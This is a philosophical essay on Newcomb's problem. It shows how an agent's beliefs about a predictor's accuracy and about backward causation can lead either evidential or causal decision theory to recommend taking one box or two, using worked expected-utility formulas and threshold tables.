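# Beliefs about the predictor and about causation as rival explanations of a choice in Newcomb's problem

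## What do evidential and causal decision theory say about Newcomb's problem?

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its beliefs and desires. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in 1969. An agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one, and keeps whatever is inside. The transparent box holds $1,000, and the opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor with a strong record has already predicted the agent's choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left the box empty if it predicted that the agent would take both. The agent knows all this but not what the predictor predicted.

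Philosophers mostly use the problem to contrast two theories of rational choice. Evidential decision theory (EDT) favours the act that would be the best news about the world, while causal decision theory (CDT) favours the act that would bring about the best results. On the usual account, EDT recommends taking one box and CDT recommends taking both, so people tend to read an agent's choice as a sign of the theory it follows. But this account assumes certain beliefs about how well the predictor knows this particular agent and what the agent's choice can affect. If the agent has other beliefs, either theory can recommend either act.

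Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, write M for the possible million and K for the sure thousand, which gives these payoffs in dollars:

| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | M = 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Take two boxes | M + K = 1,001,000 | K = 1,000 |

### The two arguments

A credence is an agent's degree of belief in something, expressed as a probability. A utility is a number for how much the agent wants an outcome, and here it corresponds to the dollar amount. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities it might yield, weighted by their probabilities. A decision rule is the formula an agent uses to rank its acts, given its credences and utilities. EDT and CDT are decision rules that both rank acts by expected utility, but they use different probabilities to calculate it.

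The argument from expected utility favours taking one box. An agent that takes only the opaque box can be almost sure that the predictor foresaw this and put the million there, so its expected payoff is nearly a million. An agent that takes both can be almost sure that the predictor foresaw that and left the opaque box empty, so its expected payoff is little more than a thousand.

The dominance argument supports taking both boxes. One act dominates another if it does better in every possible state of the world. The predictor has already acted, so the million dollars is either in the opaque box or not. If it is there, taking both boxes yields 1,001,000 dollars instead of 1,000,000; if it is not, taking both yields 1,000 dollars instead of nothing. Taking both boxes leaves the agent 1,000 dollars better off in either state, so the agent does not need to know how probable each state is.

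Dominance reasoning can go badly wrong, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass his exam or fail it. He ignores the fact that studying makes him more likely to pass. One might therefore allow dominance arguments only where the probabilities of the states are the same whichever act the agent performs. In Newcomb's problem they differ, since the million is much more likely to be there if the agent takes one box, so this restriction would rule out the dominance argument for taking both.

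Nozick considered this way out and rejected it. In a letter that Gardner printed in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* in 1974, he imagined a man who knows that his father was either S, who died of a painful inherited disease, or T, who did not carry it. The gene for the disease also inclines people toward scholarship. The man would somewhat prefer an academic life to a career in baseball, but he reasons that becoming an academic would be a sign that S was his father, so he chooses baseball. Nozick thought this "perfectly wild". The choice of career changes the man's estimate of who his father was, but not who his father was. Nozick held that dominance reasoning depends on whether the act influences the state. He added a caution, which still applies to much of the debate, that a clear case does not settle a similar but harder one, because whatever makes the second case harder may also be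 a reason to decide it differently.

His readers had split. Of the first 148 letters, 89 favoured one box and 37 favoured both.

### The evidential formula

EDT ranks an act A by its expected utility conditional on the agent's performing it:

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A, S)

The sum is over the possible states S, which here are that the million is in the box and that it isn't. P(S | A) is the agent's credence in S, supposing that it does A, and u(A, S) is the utility of doing A when S is the case.

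To put numbers in, let R stand for the predictor's accuracy: the probability that the prediction is right given the act, which the standard problem takes to be the same for both acts. With R = 0.9:

V(one box) = 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 900,000

V(two boxes) = 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 101,000

Under EDT, the expected value of taking one box is 799,000 dollars higher than that of taking two. This advantage comes mostly from the conditional difference, which is the agent's probability that the million is there given that it takes one box, minus that probability given that it takes two. Here the difference is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Multiplying it by M gives 800,000 dollars, and subtracting the K that the agent gives up leaves 799,000. At these stakes, EDT recommends taking one box until the predictor's accuracy falls almost to 50 percent.

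The phrase "right 90 per cent of the time" is looser than this definition of R. Suppose nine in ten participants take both boxes and the predictor forecasts two boxes for everybody. It will be right 90 per cent of the time, yet nobody who takes one box will find the million. An evidential agent that knew this would calculate a conditional difference of zero. The calculation requires a predictor that is right about nine in ten of those who take one box and nine in ten of those who take two.

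### The causal formula

CDT grew out of an attempt to base expected utility on causal relations, which conditional probabilities do not capture. In a 1972 letter to David Lewis, Robert Stalnaker proposed weighting each outcome by the probability of the conditional "if the agent were to do act A, outcome S would obtain." Gibbard and Harper (1978) developed the idea in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*. They held that a person weighing a major decision should ask what would happen if he performed each act. They kept the letter V for an act's value as news and used U for how effectively it serves the agent's goals. Since the choice in Newcomb's problem does not affect the prediction, the probability that the million would be there if the agent took one box equals the probability that it is there, and the same holds for taking two boxes.

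Lewis gave the formula that the later literature most often cites, in *Causal decision theory* (1981). He placed the causal information in the states themselves. A dependency hypothesis is a complete claim about how the things the agent cares about depend, and do not depend, on what it does now. The agent spreads its credence over these hypotheses and ranks each act by

U(A) = Σ P(D) × u(A, D)

where D runs over the dependency hypotheses. The credences P(D) are unconditional: the agent does not revise them on the supposition that it performs A.

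As far as the million is concerned, four dependency hypotheses are possible. The million may be there whatever the agent does, or absent whatever it does. It may be there if and only if the agent takes one box, or if and only if the agent takes both. The standard problem excludes the last two, because nothing the agent does now can reach the contents of the box. Write p for the agent's credence that the million is there regardless. Then U(one box) = p × M, and U(two boxes) = p × M + K. Two boxes lead by K, that is by 1,000 dollars, for every value of p:

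| Credence that the million is there | U(one box) | U(two boxes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 900,000 | 901,000 |
| 0.5 | 500,000 | 501,000 |
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 101,000 |

EDT compares figures in different rows of this table, the 900,000 at the top left and the 101,000 at the bottom right, because an evidential agent thinks the million likely if it takes one box and unlikely if it takes both. A causal agent compares only within a row. In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018) write that, for a hidden state s and an act a, EDT weights the state by P(s | a) and CDT by P(s). They derive the causal version by treating the act as an intervention, meaning that it is set from outside. This cuts the act off from its usual causes, so it carries no information about them.

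The two rules agree in most decisions. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the student a 90 per cent chance of passing if he studies and a 20 per cent chance if he does not. With its utilities for passing and for fun, studying has an expected utility of 0.1 and not studying has one of −0.6. A causal agent that attributed the whole difference in probability to studying would get the same figures. The rules disagree only when an act is evidence for something it does not influence.

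The two sides agree on the arithmetic but disagree about which quantity should guide a choice. Defenders of one box point to the record, in which those who took one box almost always left with a million and those who took two mostly left with a thousand. The textbook gives the causal theorist's reply that people who fly business class are richer than people who fly economy, but buying the more expensive ticket will not make anyone rich. It also offers an argument for two boxes that is harder to dismiss. In this argument, a friend has seen inside the opaque box and will signal which act would pay better. She will signal "both" whether the box is full or empty, so the agent can follow her advice without looking at the signal. One-boxers have to explain why an agent should act against advice that it knows a fully informed friend would give.

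### The beliefs that the problem stipulates

Both calculations depend on beliefs that the story assigns to the agent. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) lists thirteen conditions for a proper Newcomb problem, several of which usually go unstated. The calculations depend mostly on three beliefs.

The agent must believe that the predictor's accuracy applies to its own case. An outside observer can estimate R from the record of past predictions, but the agent also knows a great deal about itself that the record leaves out. Neal requires that none of this knowledge change the agent's probability that the prediction is right, given either act. This is a strong requirement when R is 0.9, because someone who thinks he is unusual can accept the record and still think he is among the 10% the predictor gets wrong.

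The agent must also believe that its choice has no influence on what is in the boxes. Neal therefore has the predictor fill them before the agent starts to deliberate, because thoughts the agent had before the boxes were filled could have affected the prediction through ordinary causation. He also excludes predictors that see directly into the future.

Lastly, the agent must believe it is the real participant, facing boxes whose contents are already fixed, and not, for instance, a simulation the predictor is running to make its forecast. Most statements of the problem do not mention this belief.

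The problem also stipulates that the agent cares only about the money from this one episode. Isaac Asimov, who wrote to Gardner's column, said he would take both boxes as a gesture in favour of free will, and that the gesture would be worth losing the million. Because he cared about more than the money, his choice is very weak evidence of which decision rule he followed.

A philosopher asking what it is rational to do can stipulate all of this, but a real person given the problem may not believe the instructions. Schmidtz and Wright think this doubt is the central issue in the controversy. Nozick can stipulate that the choice does not affect the box, but a chooser who has only his word for it is betting a million dollars that he is right, and may reasonably wonder whether there is a trick if the predictor also works as a stage magician. Schmidtz and Wright conclude that a chooser who cannot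 rule out influence has reason to take one box. Some of the readers who wrote to Gardner had in effect replaced the stipulations with their own beliefs. Several held that if such a predictor could exist, we might have to accept that causes can work backwards in time. Others said their choice would depend on whether the predictor had acted before or after they began to think about the problem.

Neal concedes that a participant may hold delusional beliefs, but he sets such people aside because he is asking what a well-informed chooser should do. Someone inferring an agent's decision rule from its behaviour cannot set them aside in the same way, because the agent's beliefs are also unknown.

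Suppose that the agent does want only the money, and let its beliefs vary. An evidential agent that thinks its choice says nothing about the prediction has the same credence p in the million whichever act it considers. Its two values are p × M and p × M + K, exactly those of the standard causal agent, and it takes both boxes. Now take a causal agent that gives credence 0.1 to the hypothesis that the million is there if and only if it takes one box, and the other 0.9 to hypotheses on which its choice makes no difference. One box then leads by 0.1 × 1,000,000 − 1,000 = 99,000 dollars. So each choice has two explanations, one under each rule:

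| Agent | Relevant belief | Better act, and its lead in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential, trusts the predictor | The prediction is right with probability 0.9, whichever act it performs | One box, by 799,000 |
| Evidential, does not trust the predictor | Its choice is no evidence about the prediction | Two boxes, by 1,000 |
| Causal, denies influence | Its choice cannot affect the contents of the box | Two boxes, by 1,000 |
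| Causal, allows influence | Credence 0.1 that the million is there if and only if it takes one box, and 0.9 that its choice makes no difference | One box, by 99,000 |

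## When does an evidential agent take both boxes?

An evidential agent takes both boxes when it thinks its choice is either no evidence about the prediction or evidence too weak to justify giving up a thousand dollars. How weak the evidence has to be depends on the size of the two prizes.

Write a for the agent's probability that the million is there given that it takes one box, and b for the same probability given that it takes two. The EDT formula then gives

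V(one box) = a × M

V(two boxes) = b × M + K

One box is better when a × M is greater than b × M + K. Subtracting b × M from both sides and dividing by M gives the condition

a − b > K/M

The left-hand side is the conditional difference. An evidential agent takes one box exactly when this difference is greater than K/M, which is 0.001 at the standard prizes. Its overall probability for the million doesn't affect the choice. An agent that puts a at 0.02 and b at 0.01 is nearly sure that the opaque box is empty, yet takes only that box, because the difference of 0.01 is greater than 0.001. An agent that puts both at 0.99 is nearly sure that the million is there, but takes both boxes because the difference is zero.

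*Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem* (2009), which constructs a quantum analogue of the problem, states the requirement in the same terms and mentions no accuracy rate. It asks only that a be sufficiently larger than b, and notes that one can change the prizes to suit. If the predictor is equally accurate about both acts, then a = R and b = 1 − R. The conditional difference is 2R − 1, and the condition becomes

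R > 1/2 + K/(2M)

Neal gives this threshold as 0.5005 for the standard prizes and 0.55 when M is ten times K. The table below keeps K at 1,000 dollars and varies M. The last column is for an agent that doubts the story, giving some credence to the claim that the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time about either act and the rest to the possibility that the forecast has nothing to do with its choice. If choosing does not change that credence, the agent's conditional difference is 0.8 times its credence in the claim.

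| M in dollars | Conditional difference must exceed | Accuracy must exceed | Credence in a 90 per cent predictor must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.5005 | 0.00125 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.505 | 0.0125 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.125 |
| 2,000 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| 1,001 | 0.999 | 0.9995 | Even certainty is too little |

At the standard prizes, an evidential agent takes one box if it gives the predictor even slightly more than one chance in 800 of being what the story claims. If the possible prize is only 2,000 dollars, a 40 per cent doubt about the predictor is enough to make the agent take both. At 1,001 dollars, it takes both even if it fully trusts a predictor that is right 99.9 per cent of the time, because taking one box would mean giving up a sure 1,000 dollars to gain at most one dollar more.

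These figures apply to an agent whose doubts are all reasons to think its choice uninformative. An agent could also suspect that its choice is informative in the opposite way, because the organisers are running a prank in which they reward the people they expect to take both boxes. If it thinks the prank and the official story equally likely, and the forecasts equally good in either case, the two possibilities cancel and its conditional difference is zero. If it thinks the prank more likely, the difference is negative. So an evidential agent can take both boxes at the standard prizes without being almost sure that the predictor is useless, but it needs a fairly specific suspicion.

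The thresholds also assume that a million dollars is worth a thousand times as much to the agent as a thousand dollars. If it is worth only a hundred times as much, the agent behaves roughly as the second row of the table describes.

### Why the predictor's overall accuracy is not enough

A predictor that makes the same forecast for everybody can have a good record, but the conditional difference is then zero. So it isn't enough to ask, as people often do, whether the agent thinks the predictor is reliable. In *Newcomb's many problems* (1978, first published in 1975), Levi drew attention to the ambiguity in "reliable". On Neal's account, Levi took "highly accurate" to mean that a large share of all the predictions are right, and concluded that the problem has no determinate solution because EDT requires a separate figure for each act.

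Suppose that 1,000 people face the boxes and 990 of them take both. Here are three predictors they might meet, with the conditional difference of an agent that adopts these frequencies as its own probabilities:

| Predictor | Right about the 10 who take one box | Right about the 990 who take two | Right overall | Conditional difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always forecasts two boxes | 0 | 990 | 99% | 0 |
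| Spots half of those who take one box | 5 | 985 | 99% | 0.495 |
| Right about six in ten of each group | 6 | 594 | 60% | 0.2 |

An evidential agent takes both boxes when the predictor's accuracies for the two acts add up to less than 1 + K/M, where K is the sum in the transparent box and M is the possible prize in the opaque one. It takes one box when they add up to more. A predictor that always makes the same forecast is right about everyone who performs one act and nobody who performs the other, so its accuracies add up to exactly 1. The agent therefore takes both boxes against a predictor that always forecasts two, even though that predictor is right 99 per cent of the time overall. Against a predictor that is right only 60 per cent of the time for each act, the agent takes one box, because its expected payoff is 199,000 dollars higher.

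A forecaster can get a good record without knowing anything about individuals, by making the same forecast for everyone. Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) points out that if a crowd splits five to two in favour of one box, always forecasting one box will be right more than 70 per cent of the time. Its author would take both boxes against such a predictor, and so would an evidential agent, since the million is there in any case. Robert Stalnaker, whose letter to Lewis helped to start CDT, seems to have begun with a similar belief about the predictor. Neal quotes him recalling that a predictor who was right 90 per cent of the time didn't puzzle him, because he assumed that almost everyone would take both boxes and that the predictor could safely forecast this for everybody. He later accepted that he had been wrong about what people choose, but while he held that belief, taking both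 boxes would have been the right choice for him under both EDT and CDT.

Neal answers Levi that the problem is about a predictor with some skill, so it is natural to require the same accuracy for each act. He replies similarly to Wolpert and Benford, who argue in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (2010) that the two recommendations presuppose different probabilistic relations between the choice and the prediction. As Neal describes these relations, the prediction matches the choice with high probability in one, and the two are statistically independent in the other. Neal objects that independence removes the predictor's skill, which is the defining feature of the problem, and that a causal agent can accept the correlation and still take both boxes. This is a good objection to independence as a reading of Newcomb's problem. But someone who hears the problem may still come to believe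 that the choice and the prediction are independent, as Stalnaker did, and an evidential agent with that belief takes both boxes.

An evidential agent may also take one box when she believes the predictor cannot tell people apart. In what Neal calls an impersonal Newcomb problem, the predictor makes the same forecast for everyone, based on what most people in the population do. Participants learn that the share who take one box is either 80 or 20 per cent, but not which. Someone who finds the two equally likely, and thinks of herself as typical, should treat her own choice as an 80 per cent reliable sign of what the majority does. Her conditional difference is therefore 0.6, and under EDT she should take one box, because its expected payoff is 599,000 dollars higher. Yet in this population people who take one box find the million as often as people who take two, because either everyone finds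 it or nobody does. Her choice is evidence for her only because she does not know which choice the majority makes.

Finding out what an evidential agent will do requires asking it how likely it is to get the million if it takes one box and if it takes both.

### Thinking oneself an exception

An agent can accept the predictor's record and still believe it is an exception. Neal credits the philosopher Ellery Eells, author of *Rational Decision and Causality*, with distinguishing these two kinds of belief. Type-A beliefs are about a participant picked at random. Type-B beliefs are about the person deciding, and only these matter to the decision.

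On the more usual definition of EDT, which Neal follows, an evidential agent conditions on everything it knows, including what it knows about itself. An agent that takes both boxes because it thinks it is an exception can therefore be following EDT. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, instead defines an evidential agent as one that maximises its estimate of the average payoff among members of its population who perform a given act. On that definition, an agent that accepts the predictor's record takes one box however unusual it believes itself to be. Sjölander introduces a separate rule, personal decision theory, for agents that consider their own case.

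However, an evidential agent takes both boxes only if it is very sure that it is an exception to the predictor's accuracy. Suppose it is 99 per cent sure that the predictor has no insight into people like itself, and assigns the remaining 1 per cent to the predictor being right about it nine times in ten. Its conditional difference is 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008, which is eight times the threshold at the standard prizes, so the expected value of taking one box is 7,000 dollars higher. It would take both boxes only if it were more than 99.87 per cent sure.

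Neal has calculated how much private knowledge should change a participant's confidence in the prediction. In one of his examples, the predictor sorts people into two categories of equal size and achieves an overall accuracy of 0.7. The participant knows her category and also knows that she belongs to a group the predictor ignores, such as people who get a headache while they deliberate, which makes up 20 per cent of the population. If she starts with no idea how any of these groups choose, she should put the probability that the prediction about her is right at 0.56, whichever act she performs. For somebody in the other 80 per cent, it is about 0.73. If they follow EDT, both should take one box at the standard prizes, and even the person with the headache should expect to do better by more than 120,000 dollars. If the possible prize were 5,000 dollars, one-boxing would require a probability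 above 0.6, so under EDT the person with the headache should take both boxes and the other person should take one.

Neal also considers participants who already have opinions about how people in their category choose. One of them has the smallest conditional difference in any of his calculations. She thinks the prediction is right with probability 0.769 if she takes one box and 0.287 if she takes two, so the difference is 0.056. Neal doesn't consider this a proper Newcomb problem, because her probabilities depart so far from the predictor's stated accuracy. But under EDT she should still take one box at the standard prizes, because its expected payoff is about $55,000 higher.

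Feeling somewhat special is therefore a poor explanation for an evidential agent's taking both boxes when a million is at stake. A better explanation is that, while deliberating, she thinks of what seems to be a new and clever argument for taking both. Neal suggests that such a person may doubt that a predictor who knows only her category could have foreseen the argument. Even she would need to be almost certain that it could not, and the better the predictor's record, the harder that is to justify. If the predictor is right 99.99 per cent of the time, Neal notes, she has to believe that she belongs to a very small minority.

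### Already knowing what the prediction rests on

An agent that knows how the predictor works can reach a conditional difference near zero with much less self-regard. Neal discusses a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger (2019) about a game show with an oracle called Cassandra, who is right 99 per cent of the time. A single working parent takes one box and wins the million. The next contestant is a graduate student in philosophy whose classmates have just scoffed at the parent's choice. Cassandra asked her only whether she was a philosophy graduate student. She takes both boxes, finds the opaque one empty, and wins a thousand dollars.

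Viger and his colleagues favour one box and seem to be making fun of the student who takes both. Neal replies that she chose correctly by anyone's standards. She knows that philosophy students overwhelmingly take both boxes, and that Cassandra knew only that she was a philosophy student, so before deciding she can work out that the opaque box is empty. She is in much the same position as someone who can see into both boxes, and most defenders of EDT and CDT agree that such a person should take both.

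The student needs to know little about her classmates for EDT to recommend two boxes. Suppose that Cassandra puts the million in the box only if most philosophy students would take one box. Suppose also that the student initially considered every share of one-boxers equally likely, and that she regards herself as typical. If she has since heard the opinions of n classmates, and all of them favour two boxes, her conditional difference is (n + 2)/2ⁿ⁺². With eleven classmates this is about 0.0016, and EDT still recommends one box at the standard prizes. With twelve it is about 0.0009, and EDT recommends two, because their opinions outweigh the evidence from her own choice.

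Neal then changes the story so that the student has just begun studying philosophy, after a career in military intelligence, and has not heard what other students think. Now her own choice can be evidence of what philosophy students do, and therefore of what Cassandra predicted. The conditional difference returns, unless she thinks her earlier career makes her unlike the other students.

The same thing can happen with a predictor that uses better information than Cassandra. In another of Neal's examples, 80 per cent of people belong to a category in which one in twenty takes one box, and 20 per cent belong to a category in which 55 per cent do. The predictor does best, if it is to be equally accurate about both acts, by always forecasting one box for the smaller category and forecasting one box for the larger category at random, 13.9 per cent of the time. This gives an accuracy of 0.77. What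 an evidential agent does against this predictor depends on what it knows:

| What the agent knows | Probability of the million if it takes one box | Probability if it takes two | Choice under EDT, and its lead in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| The predictor's method, but not its own category | 0.77 | 0.23 | One box, by 539,000 |
| The method, and that it is in the larger category | 0.139 | 0.139 | Two boxes, by 1,000 |
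| The method, and that it is in the smaller category | 1 | 1 | Two boxes, by 1,000 |

The agents in all three rows could truthfully say that the predictor is 77 per cent accurate. This route is therefore plausible even at the standard prizes, because the agent only has to know the facts the predictor used and what the predictor does with them. It does not have to dismiss the predictor's record or think itself special. In most statements of the problem, participants are not told the predictor's method, but some will guess at one, and a confident enough guess has the same effect. Eells's defence of EDT, known as the tickle defence, relies on similar self-knowledge. An agent that already recognises in itself the beliefs and desires that led to the prediction learns nothing more about the prediction by acting.

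### Choosing by an unpredictable device

An agent could also break the link between its choice and the prediction by randomising its choice. Neal imagines that every participant uses a randomising device, which half set to pick one box with probability 0.8 and half with probability 0.2. The predictor can tell the two groups apart perfectly but cannot foresee what a device will pick, so it forecasts the more likely act and is right 80 per cent of the time. A participant who set her device at 0.8 knows that the predictor forecast one box, so the million is there whichever act the device picks, and her conditional difference is zero.

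The agent's choice of setting is still evidence about the prediction, however. Suppose an evidential agent must obey its device but can set the probability that the device tells it to take one box. Suppose it also thinks the predictor will put the million in the box for anyone more likely than not to take only that box. Its best setting is just over one half. The million is then practically certain, and the agent has nearly an even chance of getting the extra thousand, so it expects about $1,000,500, more than it expects from simply taking one box. It takes both boxes almost half the time.

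The result depends on how the agent expects the predictor to treat participants who choose at random. Nozick stipulated that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it foresees such a participant. Neal finds this unmotivated, and compares it to a rule that penalises participants for using logarithms while they think. He also mentions a version by Scott Aaronson in which the predictor puts in the million with the same probability that the participant gives to taking one box. An evidential agent that believes the predictor follows either rule takes one box.

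The device must also be unpredictable to the predictor, not just to the agent. Someone who resolves to take one box if the digits of her phone number add up to an even number may not know what she will do until she adds them, but a predictor who can look up her number and has some insight into her methods might know. Leslie (1991) describes a chooser who has faced the boxes twenty thousand times, often deciding at the last moment and as randomly as he could, and has found the prediction right every time. An agent with that experience would have a large conditional difference even for a choice it regarded as random.

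Randomising can explain some cases in which an evidential agent takes both boxes, but it is a less likely explanation than knowledge of the predictor's method. The agent must have a randomising device, think the predictor cannot anticipate its output, and expect no penalty for using it.

### How people would choose against a modest predictor

Schmidtz and Wright note that Nozick gave no figure for the predictor's accuracy when he set out the problem. He said only that the agent has enormous confidence in the predictor. Nozick thought near certainty was crucial, and presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor had only a 0.6 probability of being right. Neal thinks many people would still take one. He points out that later philosophers have often discussed a predictor that is 90 or 95 per cent reliable, and that the usual calculation in favour of one box works just as well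 at 51 per cent.

For an agent that follows EDT, the arithmetic supports Neal. At R = 0.6, taking one box has an expected value of 600,000 dollars and taking both has an expected value of 401,000. An evidential agent that takes one box against a nearly perfect predictor should therefore do the same here, if it applies the stated accuracy to itself. But Nozick was guessing how people behave, and Neal's reply is also a guess. If Nozick is right, the people who take one box when the predictor is nearly certain to be correct, but both boxes when R = 0.6, are either not following EDT or not applying the 0.6 to themselves.

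Lower accuracy makes it easier to think that the figure applies to other people. A predictor that is right 60 per cent of the time might read one person in five perfectly and guess at random for the rest. Someone who knew this and was 95 per cent sure that she was not one of the readable people would have a conditional difference of 0.05. That is still fifty times the threshold for taking one box under EDT at the standard prizes. She would have to be more than 99.9 per cent sure for EDT to favour taking both.

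## When does belief in backward causation lead a causal agent to take one box?

At the standard prizes, a causal agent takes one box if it thinks there is at least a slight chance that its choice affects whether the million is there. The predictor's record matters to the agent only indirectly, by making such influence seem more or less likely. This influence could be backward causation, in which a later event affects an earlier one. Causes normally come before their effects, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Backward Causation* (2001) describes the idea that this order is a contingent feature of causation and could have exceptions.

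CDT allows such exceptions. An agent's causal beliefs enter Lewis's formula as its credences in dependency hypotheses, and the formula works the same way whatever those beliefs are. Price and Liu (2018) point out in *“Click!” Bait for Causalists* that if declining the thousand dollars causes the predictor to have put the million in the box, CDT agrees with EDT that the agent should take one box. Spohn (2012) notes in *Reversing 30 years of discussion* that the case for two boxes needs only the claim that the choice has no causal influence on the prediction. Putting the prediction before the choice just makes that claim vivid.

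Nozick wrote in his 1969 paper that people who believe their choice causes the money to be there face no problem and should take only the opaque box. He thought the same of people who believe that the predictor looks into the future, because such a predictor is no more likely to be wrong than a bystander watching them choose. He then set both cases aside by stipulating that the agent's decision plays no part in explaining the prediction. In a note, he conceded that backward influence might be the only basis for defending ignoring dominance in some situations. He also remarked that people who grant there is no such influence may still be unable to shake the feeling that there is.

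### How much belief in influence is enough

The condition follows from the four dependency hypotheses about the million. Let f, e, c and d be the agent's credences in them:

| Dependency hypothesis | Credence | One box pays | Two boxes pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The million is there whatever the agent does | f | M | M + K |
| The box is empty whatever the agent does | e | 0 | K |
| The million is there if and only if the agent takes one box | c | M | K |
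| The million is there if and only if the agent takes two | d | 0 | M + K |

Multiplying each payoff by its credence and adding up the columns gives

U(one box) = (f + c) × M

U(two boxes) = (f + d) × M + K

The f terms cancel when one value is subtracted from the other, so one box leads by (c − d) × M − K. A causal agent therefore takes one box exactly when

c − d > K/M

The left-hand side is the agent's net causal credence, which is its credence that the million is there if and only if it takes one box, minus its credence that the million is there if and only if it takes both. At the standard prizes, this must be greater than 0.001 for the agent to take one box. The agent's credence that the box is full whatever it chooses makes no difference.

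An evidential agent also compares a belief with K/M, but it uses its conditional difference where a causal agent uses its net causal credence. Someone who believes the predictor is 90 per cent accurate and is certain that the choice does not affect the prediction has a conditional difference of 0.8 and a net causal credence of zero.

The influence need not be fully reliable. Leslie describes a two-link chain in which the choice causes the earlier prediction, and the prediction then leads to the filling of the box by ordinary forward causation. Either link might be unreliable. Suppose an agent has credence 0.01 that such a chain exists, and thinks that if it does, taking one box would give the million a 90 per cent chance of being there and taking two would give it a 10 per cent chance. The agent's net causal credence is 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008, so the causal expected value of taking one box is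 7,000 dollars higher than that of taking two.

The size of the prize matters a great deal. Mackie (1977), in *Newcomb's Paradox and the Direction of Causation*, cut the possible prize to 10,000 dollars, because he found it hard to say whether a million would be a blessing or a curse. At his prizes the threshold is 0.1, a hundred times higher. The table shows the better act, and its lead in dollars, for four causal agents:

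| Credence: million if and only if one box | Credence: million if and only if two | Net causal credence | M = 1,000,000 | M = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0 | 0.0005 | Two boxes, by 500 | Two boxes, by 995 |
| 0.002 | 0 | 0.002 | One box, by 1,000 | Two boxes, by 980 |
| 0.03 | 0.0295 | 0.0005 | Two boxes, by 500 | Two boxes, by 995 |
| 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | One box, by 149,000 | One box, by 500 |

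The agent in the second row is 99.8 per cent sure that nothing it does now can affect the contents of the box. If asked whether it believed in backward causation, it would sincerely say no. If it divides that 99.8 per cent equally between a full box and an empty one, taking one box is worth 501,000 dollars and taking two is worth 500,000, so it takes one. This is an ordinary gamble in which the agent gives up a thousand dollars for a one in 500 chance of gaining a million.

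The agent in the third row thinks it much more likely that its choice influences what is in the opaque box, but it takes both boxes because it has almost no idea which choice would make the money more likely to be there. For example, it might suspect that a predictor who can see the future would enjoy rewarding greedy agents.

### Dummett and acting for the sake of the past

The philosopher Michael Dummett argued that acting to bring about a past event can be rational. Price and Liu quote an example from a paper he published in 1954. Dummett finds that whenever he says "Click!" before opening an envelope, it turns out not to contain a bill. This goes on for months, and he can find no ordinary explanation. He concludes that it would be rational to keep saying the word so that the letter will not be a bill.

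An obvious objection is that the envelope already contains a bill or doesn't, so saying the word is either pointless or too late. The same reasoning supports taking both boxes. Dummett replied that he was claiming that saying the word prevents anyone from having sent him a bill the day before, not that it turns a bill into a letter from a friend. Likewise, a causal agent that believes in backward causation can accept that the million has been either in the box or absent from it since the predictor left, and think that this is partly because of what it is about to do.

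Price and Liu turn the example into a Newcomb problem by charging Dummett tuppence each time he says the word. Staying silent now dominates, since it saves him the money. If a bill costs him a pound, which was then 240 pence, the causal threshold is 2/240, or just over 0.8 per cent. Months of envelopes without a single bill might well raise someone's net causal credence above that.

In 1954 Dummett called this relation only "quasi-causation", because he thought a cause starts a process and so cannot come after its effects. He dropped the qualification in *Bringing About the Past* (1964). The difference matters because under CDT an agent should say the word if it thinks doing so causes the absence of a bill, but not if it sees only a correlation.

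Schmidt (1998), in *Newcomb's Paradox Realized with Backward Causation*, retells another of Dummett's examples. The young men of a tribe travel for two days to hunt lions, hunt for two days and travel two days home. Their chief dances throughout the six days to make them brave, including the last two, when the hunt is over. He has found that the men were brave when he danced and not when he didn't, and he won't hear how they did until they return.

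Dummett's defence relies partly on the chief's ignorance, since a chief who already knew the result would seem to have no reason to dance. Garrett (2016), in *Dummett on Bringing About the Past*, agrees with Dummett that affecting an earlier event is no harder to make sense of than affecting a later one, but sees no need to restrict what the agent knows. Newcomb's problem meets the restriction anyway, because the agent cannot see into the opaque box.

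### Schmidt's very small predictors

Schmidt wanted a physically plausible Newcomb problem in which the player influences the past. In his story, a philosopher wakes on his birthday and finds two open boxes. One holds a cheque for £1,000. The other looks empty, but a note says it holds a cheque too small to see, made out for either £1,000,000 or nothing, depending on a prediction about whether he will take the £1,000. He has a minute to decide. He assumes his sister is playing a joke, takes everything, and finds the tiny cheque is worth nothing.

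Over the next year, thousands of people report the same game, and the predictions are always right. The predictors turn out to be "dwarfs" far smaller than the particles in human bodies. They can measure those particles precisely enough to forecast human behaviour up to 24 hours ahead. On his next birthday, the philosopher leaves the £1,000 on the table and receives a million.

Schmidt argues that the choice influenced what the dwarfs wrote the day before. He admits that one could instead say that an earlier arrangement of particles caused both the prediction and the choice. But he thinks people who lived with such games would find it more natural to say that the choice caused the prediction, since leaving the £1,000 is a means of getting the million. They would also hold players responsible for the result. To show this, he replaces the dwarfs with robots that kill a dwarf whenever they predict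 that the player will take the £1,000. He thinks a court would convict a player who knew this and took the money anyway.

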